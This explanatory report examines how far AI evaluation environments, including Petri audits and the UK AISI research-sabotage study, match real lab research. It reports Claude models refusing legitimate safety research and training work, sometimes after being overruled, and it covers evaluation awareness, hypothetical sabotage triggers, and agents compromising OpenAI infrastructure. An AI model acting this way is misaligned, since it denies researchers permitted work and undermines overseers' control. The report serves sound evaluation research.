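# How Well AI Evaluation Environments Represent Real Research Workflows

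## What an evaluation environment is, and how it differs from a research workflow

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside institute runs on a model to learn what it can do or how it behaves. The *evaluation environment* is everything the model can see and act on during the test: instructions, files, tools, users, and the responses those tools and users give. The environment for a quiz is a list of questions. But companies now give models work that lasts for hours or days, including parts of the research that produces the next model. Testing that work requires an environment closer to a workplace, though testers usually build a much simplified version.

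A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an *agent* when software lets it work on a task over many steps, calling tools that do things like run commands or edit files, and reading the results. This software is the *harness*, which some papers call a "scaffold". It supplies the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the tools and any memory. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of messages, actions and tool results in one run.

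Results depend on the harness as well as on the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) writes deployed behaviour as $B = f(M, S, C)$, where $M$ is the model, $S$ the harness and $C$ the context of use (the users, the task and who oversees it). In the paper's experiment, three models answered medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, and raters who did not know which prompt had been used scored the 180 transcripts. One prompt told the model to state its assumptions and uncertainties alongside its answer. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for helping users check the answer from 0.42 to 2.00, the top of the scale, but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. A test result therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and applying it to another harness requires further evidence.

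A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, while an *alignment evaluation* tests what it tends to do, in particular whether it acts against its instructions or its users' interests. One environment can serve both purposes. For example, testers who ask an agent to speed up a program can test its capability by measuring the speed-up and its alignment by checking whether it faked the timing.

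Both kinds of test stand in for real use. For research agents, that is mostly *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. *Representativeness* is how closely behaviour measured in the test matches behaviour in real use. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Henry, 2026) describes two ways an evaluation can be unrepresentative. It has "distributional invalidity" when its inputs do not resemble those in real use, and "scope invalidity" when it judges single outputs while the real system produces long trajectories. A benchmark of real users' questions, each answered once, can avoid distributional invalidity and still have scope invalidity.

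### One research task and its test version

Suppose a laboratory wants to improve its training recipe, the data mixture and settings it uses to train a model, and a researcher asks an agent to look into it. On the first day, the agent reads a codebase that dozens of people have edited, along with notes from an earlier attempt that failed for reasons nobody wrote down. It then starts a batch of small training runs. By morning, one has crashed and two others have given conflicting results. On the second day, a colleague fixes a bug in the data-loading code, which makes the agent's baseline out of date. On the third day, the researcher decides that cost matters more than she had thought and asks for a cheaper recipe instead of a better one. The agent's write-up goes to a team that must decide whether to include the change in a large run. The team can confirm that the gain is real only from the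 results of that run, weeks later.

The example is invented, but its stages are ordinary. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, lists the steps of the company's research: designing an improvement, writing evaluations, building infrastructure to test the idea at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merging what works into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole research cycle.

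In the test version, the agent starts in a fresh folder with a small training script, a dataset and a single instruction to get the lowest error it can within eight hours on one graphics processor. When time is up, a program computes the error on data the agent has not seen and prints a score, and the tester deletes the folder. CORE-Bench, an existing benchmark, is similar. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun everything and confirm the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

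Testers work this way so that every model starts from the same point, other people can repeat the run, and mistakes do no harm. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that laboratories need comparable scores but think current practice often puts comparability ahead of validity. Anthropic holds that public benchmarks are informative about capabilities but cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, because measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies.

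### Where a test can depart from the work

Engineers who train robots in simulators have long dealt with a version of this problem, which they call the sim-to-real gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, carry the robotics account over to language-model agents. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent acting over time. The world is in some state; the agent takes an action; a transition rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state; and a reward function scores what happened. The agent usually sees only an observation of the state, which may be partial or wrong. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, then the gap is

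$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

where $\psi_s$ is some measure taken in the simulation and $\psi_r$ is the same measure taken in the real environment. An agent that finishes 80% of its tasks in the test and 50% at work has a gap of 30 points. If the measure is a rate of misconduct, a negative gap means that the test understated the problem.

The formula is hard to apply to research work for two reasons. First, it needs the same measure for the test and the real project, and for the training recipe, no program produces a score at the end of the real project. Second, errors can cancel. If a test leaves out both colleagues who could help the agent and old, half-broken code that would slow it down, the success rate might be about right even though the agent's behaviour is quite different. The four parts are therefore worth examining separately.

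**Observation** is what the agent sees. In the fresh folder, every file is relevant and the instruction is complete. In the laboratory, the agent might find three documents with three different baselines, the newest of which is wrong. Liu and colleagues illustrate this gap with figures from a study of tool calling in several languages. When the instructions changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. Typically, the model understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software expected English. A research codebase has many more such conventions than a clean test folder.

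The available *actions* differ too. Our test agent has a command line and one processor. An agent in a real research workflow might also have a shared cluster, a way to message people, and two launch scripts with nearly the same name, one of them obsolete. Liu and colleagues suggest testing how agents handle confusing tools by adding decoys that copy the right tool's name but have empty or incorrect parameter descriptions. For alignment evaluations, missing actions matter more than confusing ones. An agent cannot delete a colleague's saved model to free up disk space if the folder doesn't contain one, so we can't tell from a clean result whether it would.

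Evaluation environments also differ from real research in the *transition*, or how the world responds to the agent's actions. Simulated tools tend to return complete answers at once, while real ones time out, fail halfway or return results in the wrong order. In research, the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran containers (isolated software environments) for training. It then restored the service with heavy restrictions, and teams had to reconfigure their workflows. A multi-day project under way that week would have lost its tools partway through. Most testers would probably not include such an interruption in a benchmark.

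The last part is *reward*, or what counts as success. The test scores only the final error. Researchers in the laboratory also care what the recipe costs to run, whether other people can understand the change, and whether a gain on a small model holds on a large one. Liu and colleagues warn that agents tend to overfit to accuracy and neglect delay and expense. They report in one place that, of the four gaps, reward conditions degrade performance most, but write in another that the mismatch is often worst in the transition. Their evidence comes from short tool-calling tasks, so it can't show which gap matters most in research.

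Their remedy, borrowed from robotics, is to deliberately vary the simulation with typing errors, timeouts, truncated results and hidden fees. This should make a test more robust to the kinds of trouble its designer has thought of. It does less to address the differences in the table below, which come more from how the work is structured than from noise in it.

| Difference | Typical test | Research workflow |
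|---|---|---|
| Duration | Minutes or hours, with a fixed limit | Days or weeks, over many sessions |
| Accumulated history | A fresh folder | Old code, past runs, notes, earlier mistakes |
| Goals | One complete instruction | Vague at first, revised as results come in |
| Colleagues and other agents | None, or one simulated user | Many people and agents sharing code and hardware |
| Feedback | An automatic score | Late and often ambiguous |
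| Consequences | The tester discards everything | Other people depend on the code, data and computing power |

A model may also infer from these differences, such as how tidy the environment is, that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

### How much research agents now do

The right-hand column of the table matters because agents inside the laboratories seem to do much more than short tasks. The evidence for this is the companies' figures for 2026, nearly all of which are self-reported.

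OpenAI estimates that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday, up from less than one before June. On September 6 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under people's direction and can handle "well-defined" pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced human several days. The "well-defined" limit is important because it excludes the vague and shifting goals that separate the training-recipe project from its test version. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI calculated its success rates with an automated classifier and counted only tasks with an outcome it could establish, so even this measurement of real work is weighted towards tasks that are easy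 to check.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy with no human in the loop), according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In August 2026, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. No measured area had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform.

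According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the prototype index by examining internal work records, including Slack messages. The index provides evidence about how much work people delegate, but little evidence about how well the agents do it.

Hours are also hard to interpret. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* covers an Anthropic study which found that, by August, the agents employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves, and that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes the waiting, the agents' active hours come to about 1.2 times the human ones. Either way, people are a large part of how these agents work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint inside the company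 as Claude generates more of the code. A test without people leaves out both the waiting and the corrections.

One partial outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, which worked with Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* summarises the result. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Staff were using the models mainly as assistants, and progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take more than usual on trust. METR also cautioned that its index of model performance covers tasks that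 are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, so the check has the same representativeness problem as other evaluations.

Long runs are the exception in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites Anthropic data showing that the median stretch of work without human intervention lasted about 45 seconds across users, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A short test may represent the median step well, but it is less reliable for predicting a project made of hundreds of such steps.

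### How existing benchmarks score on workflow and oversight

Vishwarupe and colleagues assessed sixteen well-known benchmarks on eight dimensions, including one they call workflow and oversight realism. On this dimension, a benchmark scores 0 if it grades isolated outputs, 1 if it includes a workflow or tools but does not seriously evaluate responsibility, review or policy constraints, and 2 if factors such as policies, review structures or limits of authority help determine what counts as success. Two trained coders from outside the team scored each benchmark independently. Their agreement across all eight dimensions was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

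One benchmark, τ-bench, scored 2 for workflow and oversight. Its agent interacts with a simulated user, calls tools and must follow written policies. Ten benchmarks scored 1 and five scored 0. The scores of 1 look generous. Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard received theirs because their prompts came from real users, which is not a criterion for that score, and MMLU-Pro also scored 1 even though it is a set of exam-style questions.

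Realistic data did not guarantee a realistic test. WildBench takes its tasks from more than a million real conversations but grades a single final response to each against a checklist. The coders also found that none of the sixteen benchmarks measured whether a model's output helps a user verify it, and only τ-bench partly measured whether the user can steer how the model works. Both gaps would matter to the team deciding whether to adopt the new training recipe, who need to know what the agent tried and why they should believe it.

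Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the objection that companies already monitor their deployed systems directly. They argue that such monitoring tracks whether a system meets the deployer's goals (clicks, retention, completed tasks) and does not validate alignment claims based on benchmarks. This seems right, but their review has a more important limitation for research work. It covers mostly chat and question-answering benchmarks, and none of them gives a model a research project. Tests built around the daily work of an AI laboratory could well score higher.

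## Tests that simulate a research assistant inside an AI laboratory

In some alignment evaluations, testers place a model in a simulated AI company, give it safety research to do and look for *research sabotage*, which means deliberately doing research badly, or altering it, while appearing to help. In this arrangement, called an *automated audit*, a second language model plays the colleagues and makes up the output of the tools, so very little in the simulation is real.

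The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes a detailed example in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The tests are built on Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that people outside the company will see the results as neutral.

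### How an automated audit runs

Petri uses three models in separate roles. The *target* is the model under test. The *auditor*, which Souly and colleagues call the "evaluator", simulates everyone and everything the target interacts with. The *judge* scores the transcript afterwards.

An audit starts from a scenario description, which can be as short as a paragraph. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation calls these descriptions seed instructions and supplies more than 170. Suppose a tester writes that the target works as a research assistant in an AI company, and that a researcher will ask it for training examples to make the next model less inclined to resist shutdown. The auditor then writes a system prompt for the target, defines tools for tasks such as reading files and running commands, and writes the researcher's first message.

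The target might begin by calling the file-reading tool to look at existing training examples. The file does not exist, so the auditor writes plausible contents for it, and the target receives that text as the tool's result. If the target then runs a script, the auditor makes up the output, including any error messages. The exchange continues for up to 30 turns, unless the tester changes the limit.

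Testers can therefore simulate replacing a model without actually doing so. But nothing the target writes ever runs, so a subtle bug it put into a training script would not make any training run worse. Someone would have to notice the bug by reading the script.

The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach. It often does so when the target refuses or remarks that the situation looks like a test. One scenario can then produce several branches with different results, so Souly and colleagues report evaluation awareness in three ways: in *any branch*, in the *last branch*, and as an *average over branches*. If the target mentions testing in the first branch, refuses without mentioning it in the second, and does the work without comment in the third, it shows evaluation awareness by the first measure but not the second, and the average is one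 in three.

The any-branch figure is the natural way to tell whether a behaviour can happen at all. The last-branch figure depends as much on the auditor's skill as on the target, because the auditor can keep rolling back until it gets a branch without the problem. Souly and colleagues point out that the auditor may only have found a branch where it can't detect the target's awareness, though they expect this effect to be small with current models.

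When the conversation ends, the judge reads the transcript. Petri comes with 38 scoring dimensions, including sycophancy, evaluation awareness and concretely dangerous actions. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each dimension and justifies each score in writing, citing particular messages.

### The UK institute's case study

Souly and colleagues tested whether a model working inside an AI company would undermine AI safety research. In each scenario, the model being tested (the "target") has to change, improve or monitor the behaviour of a "subject" model, which may be a different model or the target itself. The target can do the job badly in ways that would leave the subject less altered than the researchers intended, or closer to the target's own values.

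The researchers found standard Petri often unconvincing. Without enough guidance, the auditor invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned results that looked fake and didn't behave like a real user. To leave it less to invent, the researchers intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers, and worked out from them which tools Claude Code has and how it manages the text the model can see at one time. They then wrote a harness with a long system prompt and a fixed set of tools, imitating a version of Claude Code that Anthropic might use internally. The auditor, always Claude Sonnet 4.5, still wrote the user's messages and the tool results.

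Each scenario combines one setting from each of four factors.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Research motivation | Safety-relevant (for example, reducing a model's self-preservation or its unwarranted whistle-blowing) or general (improving its mathematics, fixing its tool-calling errors) |
| Research activity | For example, writing synthetic training data, summarising experiments, or choosing monitors to flag production traffic |
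| Replacement threat | The subject has the target's own name, or it is a different model |
| Autonomy | The target works alone and calls a tool when it has finished, or it helps a user interactively |

Varying one factor at a time can help explain a result. For instance, if sabotage appeared only when the research would alter the target itself, self-preservation would be a likely cause. Souly and colleagues chose the safety-relevant motivations to provoke unusual behaviour, drawing on their interactions with Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. That makes sense when searching for misconduct, but the scenarios are not a sample of a laboratory's ordinary work, so the measured rates don't estimate how often any behaviour would occur in normal use.

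The team tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not GPT-5's.

The researchers confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader, with notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in each scenario, flagged a small share of runs. The researchers read a subset of the flagged transcripts and judged every one a false positive. In most of them, the model had done something less than ideal and given a reasonable justification. The researchers couldn't completely rule out sabotage in these cases, but their best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

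Reading flagged transcripts removes false alarms, but it can't find sabotage that the grader missed. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was hard to tune because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on. Its miss rate is therefore unknown. Researchers could estimate it by planting known sabotage in some transcripts and counting how many the grader catches.

The team did find many refusals. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often declined to help with the safety-relevant research, while Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused much less often. The motivation of the research affected refusals most. Removing the threat of replacement made no overall difference, which is evidence against a simple explanation based on self-preservation. When refusing, models sometimes objected to the research itself, saying for example that a model should be able to blow the whistle when appropriate. They also objected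 to their own role, saying that they should not take part in training themselves or that changes to production models needed human approval.

Working alone, the two models often called the completion tool without attempting the task. The harness then sent automatic notifications to continue. After two or three of these, the models sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and did it.

The auditor caused some of the refusals. It was instructed to find misalignment, and it sometimes made supposedly harmless tasks more objectionable. For example, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one that taught the model to solve students' homework instead of giving them teaching advice. When Souly and colleagues removed the instruction, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often but Opus 4.5 refused slightly more, so pressure from the auditor can't explain all the refusals.

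The models also refused requests outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text for the case study, saying it did not want to help with research involving deception. On another project, a researcher asked it through Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use. It agreed only after the researcher wrote a page explaining why the research was important, and Opus 4.5 refused even then. These two anecdotes are a rare case of the same behaviour appearing in both a simulated laboratory and a real one, though they don't establish how often it occurs.

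Refusals also reduce the evidence behind the sabotage result, because a model that openly declines a task has no opportunity to sabotage it quietly. The safety-relevant scenarios, which the test was mainly about, had the most refusals and so provide the least evidence about sabotage.

### Whether the simulation passes for real work

Souly and colleagues checked their harness by comparing its transcripts with real ones. They took logs of the institute's own staff using Claude Code and had a language model summarise each session as a task. They then ran those tasks through the harness to produce simulated versions of ordinary work. Finally, they showed a model two transcripts in random order and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation.

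When the simulated work was ordinary, most models did worse than chance (50%) at telling it from real work, and the best, Opus 4.5, reached 62%. Given one sabotage scenario from the new harness and one from standard Petri, Sonnet 4.5 judged the new harness's scenario less test-like 74% of the time. But the models could still reliably tell the sabotage scenarios from real work.

The 62% result covers only Claude models because GPT-5 did not take part in this comparison. Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real transcripts, while each judging model produced the simulated ones it judged. Opus 4.5 may therefore have detected differences between its own style and Sonnet's as well as any flaws in the simulation. The real transcripts also came from everyday programming at a government institute, which may not resemble a long project inside an AI company.

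The researchers separately counted how often models mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Across the scenarios, Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%, respectively. GPT-5 never did, but this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test, because it writes little when calling tools and its reasoning was hidden.

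Souly and colleagues separate two causes of evaluation awareness. *Environment-driven* awareness comes from artificial details, such as a tool result that looks made up. *Task-driven* awareness comes from what the model is asked to do. For example, asking a model to make its successor less likely to report wrongdoing is suspicious however well the tools work. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a short account of the same study, concludes that the harness mostly fixed the first problem but not the second. An add-on to the latest version of Petri makes the environment even more realistic by running tests with a model's real system prompt and harness.

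They argue that task-driven awareness may not invalidate a test. A model that would meet the same tasks in real use would be just as suspicious there, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide. This holds as long as the mix of tasks is the same, but their scenarios concentrate on the most contentious research a laboratory might do. A real research assistant would probably meet such a request amid weeks of routine work, with real colleagues and a long record of real files, and would have less reason to suspect a test.

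### What simulated people get wrong

In an interactive audit, the auditor has to simulate both a person and a computer. Researchers have measured how well models simulate people in customer service, using τ-bench, the benchmark that Vishwarupe and colleagues rated highest for workflow and oversight. A simulated customer asks an agent to change an order or a flight, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Because the scoring is automatic, researchers can replace the simulated customers with real people and keep everything else the same.

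Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model that played the customer and kept GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A difference of 9 points is large enough to change the ranking of two agents.

Next they recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer over five attempts, and took three from each level between 0% and 100%, so simulated success across the 18 tasks averages 50%. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time overall, but its success rates at each level differed from the simulated ones by 15 points on average. It succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always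 failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the team selected them, since five failures in a row don't prove that the true success rate is zero, but selection explains the gap on the moderate tasks less easily.

The simulated customer was also a worse stand-in for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, with average gaps of 20.3 and 11.7 points. The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

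A larger comparison found that simulated users mostly made tasks too easy for the agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people work through 165 airline and retail tasks with a GPT-5.2 agent, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful one. The transcripts show some of the reasons. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, against 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were polite about a third as often. They also complained, and they tended to give their details bit by bit, whereas simulators put everything in the first message.

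Stronger models were not reliably better at simulating people. In one small trial, Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a persona prompt telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

Replacing human users with simulated ones changes why conversations fail as well as how often. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, and decided who was at fault in each. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with human customers. Most failures with human customers came from the customer misunderstanding something, leaving something out or only partly following the task.

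Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding or research, so their percentages should not be applied there, though simulated users may well show the same habits. The researcher in the training-recipe example changed her mind on the third day about what she wanted. A simulated researcher would more likely have stated the complete goal in her first message and kept to it. It's hard to say which way such habits would bias a sabotage test. A simulated colleague who politely accepts a poor result gives the target more room to cheat, but one who never gives a confused or impatient instruction removes some situations where the target might go wrong. In the UK study, the models mentioned testing about as often when they worked alone as when they had a simulated user, so the user was probably not the main clue that they were being tested.

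An audit uses models at every stage, and their errors can compound. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes a rough bound: the validity of a score is at most the product of the validity of the tasks, the simulation and the judging. If these keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the signal, the final score keeps at most 42%. The bound is a heuristic, and nobody has measured these percentages for a sabotage audit. Caban's related warning about pipelines that use only one provider's models, which may share blind spots, is more directly useful. The UK team's auditor and three of its four targets were Anthropic models, and in the tests of Sonnet 4.5 the auditor and the target were the same model.

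### What a clean result proves

If a team runs 300 audits of 30 turns each and sees no sabotage, it is unclear how much that shows about an agent that will work for 3,000 turns on a real project. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the case study.

The calculation needs two assumptions. Every turn carries the same small probability $p$ of a failure, and turns are independent, so that what happens on one doesn't change the odds on another. The probability of getting through all 9,000 turns without a failure is then $(1-p)^{9000}$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record this long would turn up only 5% of the time:

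$$(1-p)^{9000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{9000} = \frac{1}{3000}$$

Statisticians call this shortcut, three divided by the number of clean trials, the rule of three. One failure in 3,000 turns sounds rare. But the chance of at least one failure in a 3,000-turn run at that rate is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{3000}\right)^{3000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

The 300 clean audits therefore don't rule out a 63% chance that the 3,000-turn run will contain a failure, though the actual risk could be zero. To lower that upper bound to 5%, the team would need about 5,800 clean audits of the same length, and about 30,000 to lower it to 1%.

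The calculation also assumes that the team notices every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound on $p$ doubles and the 63% becomes 86%. The 300 runs also may not be independent. A team that runs ten scenarios thirty times each learns much more about those ten scenarios than about an eleventh.

The bound is weaker if the risk per turn rises during a run, as it might if an agent's mistakes accumulate or its original instructions become a smaller part of its context. Suppose the risk on each turn is proportional to the turn's number, so that turn 20 is twice as risky as turn 10. The clean audits still limit the total risk in a 30-turn run to about 1%, but a run 100 times as long has about 10,000 times the total risk. The bound then allows around 100 failures in a single long run, so it rules out almost nothing. If the risk were concentrated in the first few turns, the constant-rate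 calculation would be too pessimistic. Tests that stop at turn 30 can't show which pattern holds over 3,000 turns.

The bound can fail altogether when misbehaviour depends on a rare trigger. For example, an agent might sabotage a project only if it finds an email about its own retirement, and one real task in a thousand might contain such an email. A team that draws 300 real tasks at random would then have a 74% chance of missing every task with the email. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform had one task, about 30 would encounter the trigger. If the team writes its own scenarios and doesn't think to include the email, running more of them won't reveal the sabotage.

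Souly and colleagues list as their first limitation that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that no one would catch it, or only after some trigger they did not test. They also note that they covered a limited set of research activities and did not examine other routes to harm, such as poisoned data, and that evaluation awareness complicates their results. They describe the findings as initial evidence and want to develop methods that actively search for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

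The institute's April 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues), partly addresses the trigger problem. It ran two evaluations on Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7. One gives the model opportunities for sabotage, as before. The other puts it into a trajectory in which sabotage is already under way and records whether it carries on. This can reveal a readiness to continue that might take thousands of ordinary runs to surface, but it doesn't measure how often the model would start sabotage by itself.

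### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The arithmetic above records only whether each run failed, so it uses very little of the information in the run. A few research groups have tried to learn more from the same number of tests by assessing how close each run came to failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Even a query that the model nearly always handles safely may have a probability of, say, one in 10,000. If query $i$ has probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure over $n$ queries is

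$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

This calculation does not assume the constant rate used earlier. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a small test set may not contain, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ should roughly follow a straight line, $a\psi + b$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the score that only one query in $n$ would exceed, which is their forecast for the worst query among $n$.

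To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used at most 1,000 of them to forecast the worst score among up to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

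The researchers also tested the method on misaligned actions, which are closer to the concerns of a sabotage audit. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different system prompts and asked it two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, which is when a forecast would be most useful. As the researchers caution, choosing between two written options is very different from doing research. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and invented sabotage scenarios do not.

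A second difficulty is measuring small probabilities, because testing a single answer to each request can miss rare harmful ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

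Since nobody can sample that heavily for every test, they use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, and sample from that version, where harmful answers are common. They then weight each answer $x_i$ by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

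Here $q$ is the unsafe version, $k$ is the number of samples, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording of a scenario may not hold for another.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. Angell and colleagues need examples of the bad behaviour to build their unsafe model. Yang and colleagues don't, because they adjust the model's weights with a training signal that rewards getting closer to the event. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events of the type that was easiest to verify, it was over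 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with the training included.

Those tests used GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. Both are much smaller than the models that do research. Long runs are also a problem because the weight on a whole trajectory is the product of the ratios for every token (a word or part of a word) in it. If the two models differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is off by a factor of about 21,000, and a research agent can write far more than 1,000 tokens in a day. A few trajectories with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

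Testers also need access to the model's internals to build the unsafe version, so anyone limited to a company's public interface cannot build it. The method of Yang and colleagues also estimates the chance of a failure for only one fixed input. In the retirement-email example, it could estimate how often the agent turns to sabotage after reading the email, but someone would first have to think of including the email in the test.

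## Why success on short steps does not predict success on long tasks

In capability evaluations, an agent that gets almost every short step right can still fail most long projects, and its short-step results may do little to predict those failures. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of this decline in success as tasks get longer.

In *error compounding*, the steps of a long task are no harder than those of a short one, but more of them have to go right. Long tasks may also contain *harder steps*. In the training-recipe project, for example, working out why two runs gave conflicting results is harder than anything in the eight-hour test version. Finally, in *history dependence*, earlier work makes later work harder. The agent may have left a bug in the code, or its record of past messages may have grown long and full of mistakes.

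Each cause can produce the same falling success curve, but short tests can reveal some causes better than others. Testers can predict the effect of compounding from short tests, and they can add the harder steps to those tests if they know what the steps are. They can't detect history dependence if every test starts from a fresh folder.

### How small error rates compound

Compounding follows the same arithmetic as the run of clean audits, except that $p$ is now the chance that a step succeeds. The chance of finishing a task that needs all $n$ of its steps is $p^n$. Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which the agent has even odds:

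$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If steps fail independently, an agent that is 99% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. A short test can easily miss this difference. In a test of 100 separate steps, the more reliable agent gets a perfect score 90% of the time, but the less reliable one still does so 37% of the time.

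*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to argue that slow gains on short benchmarks can hide fast gains on long tasks. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a benchmark score but makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

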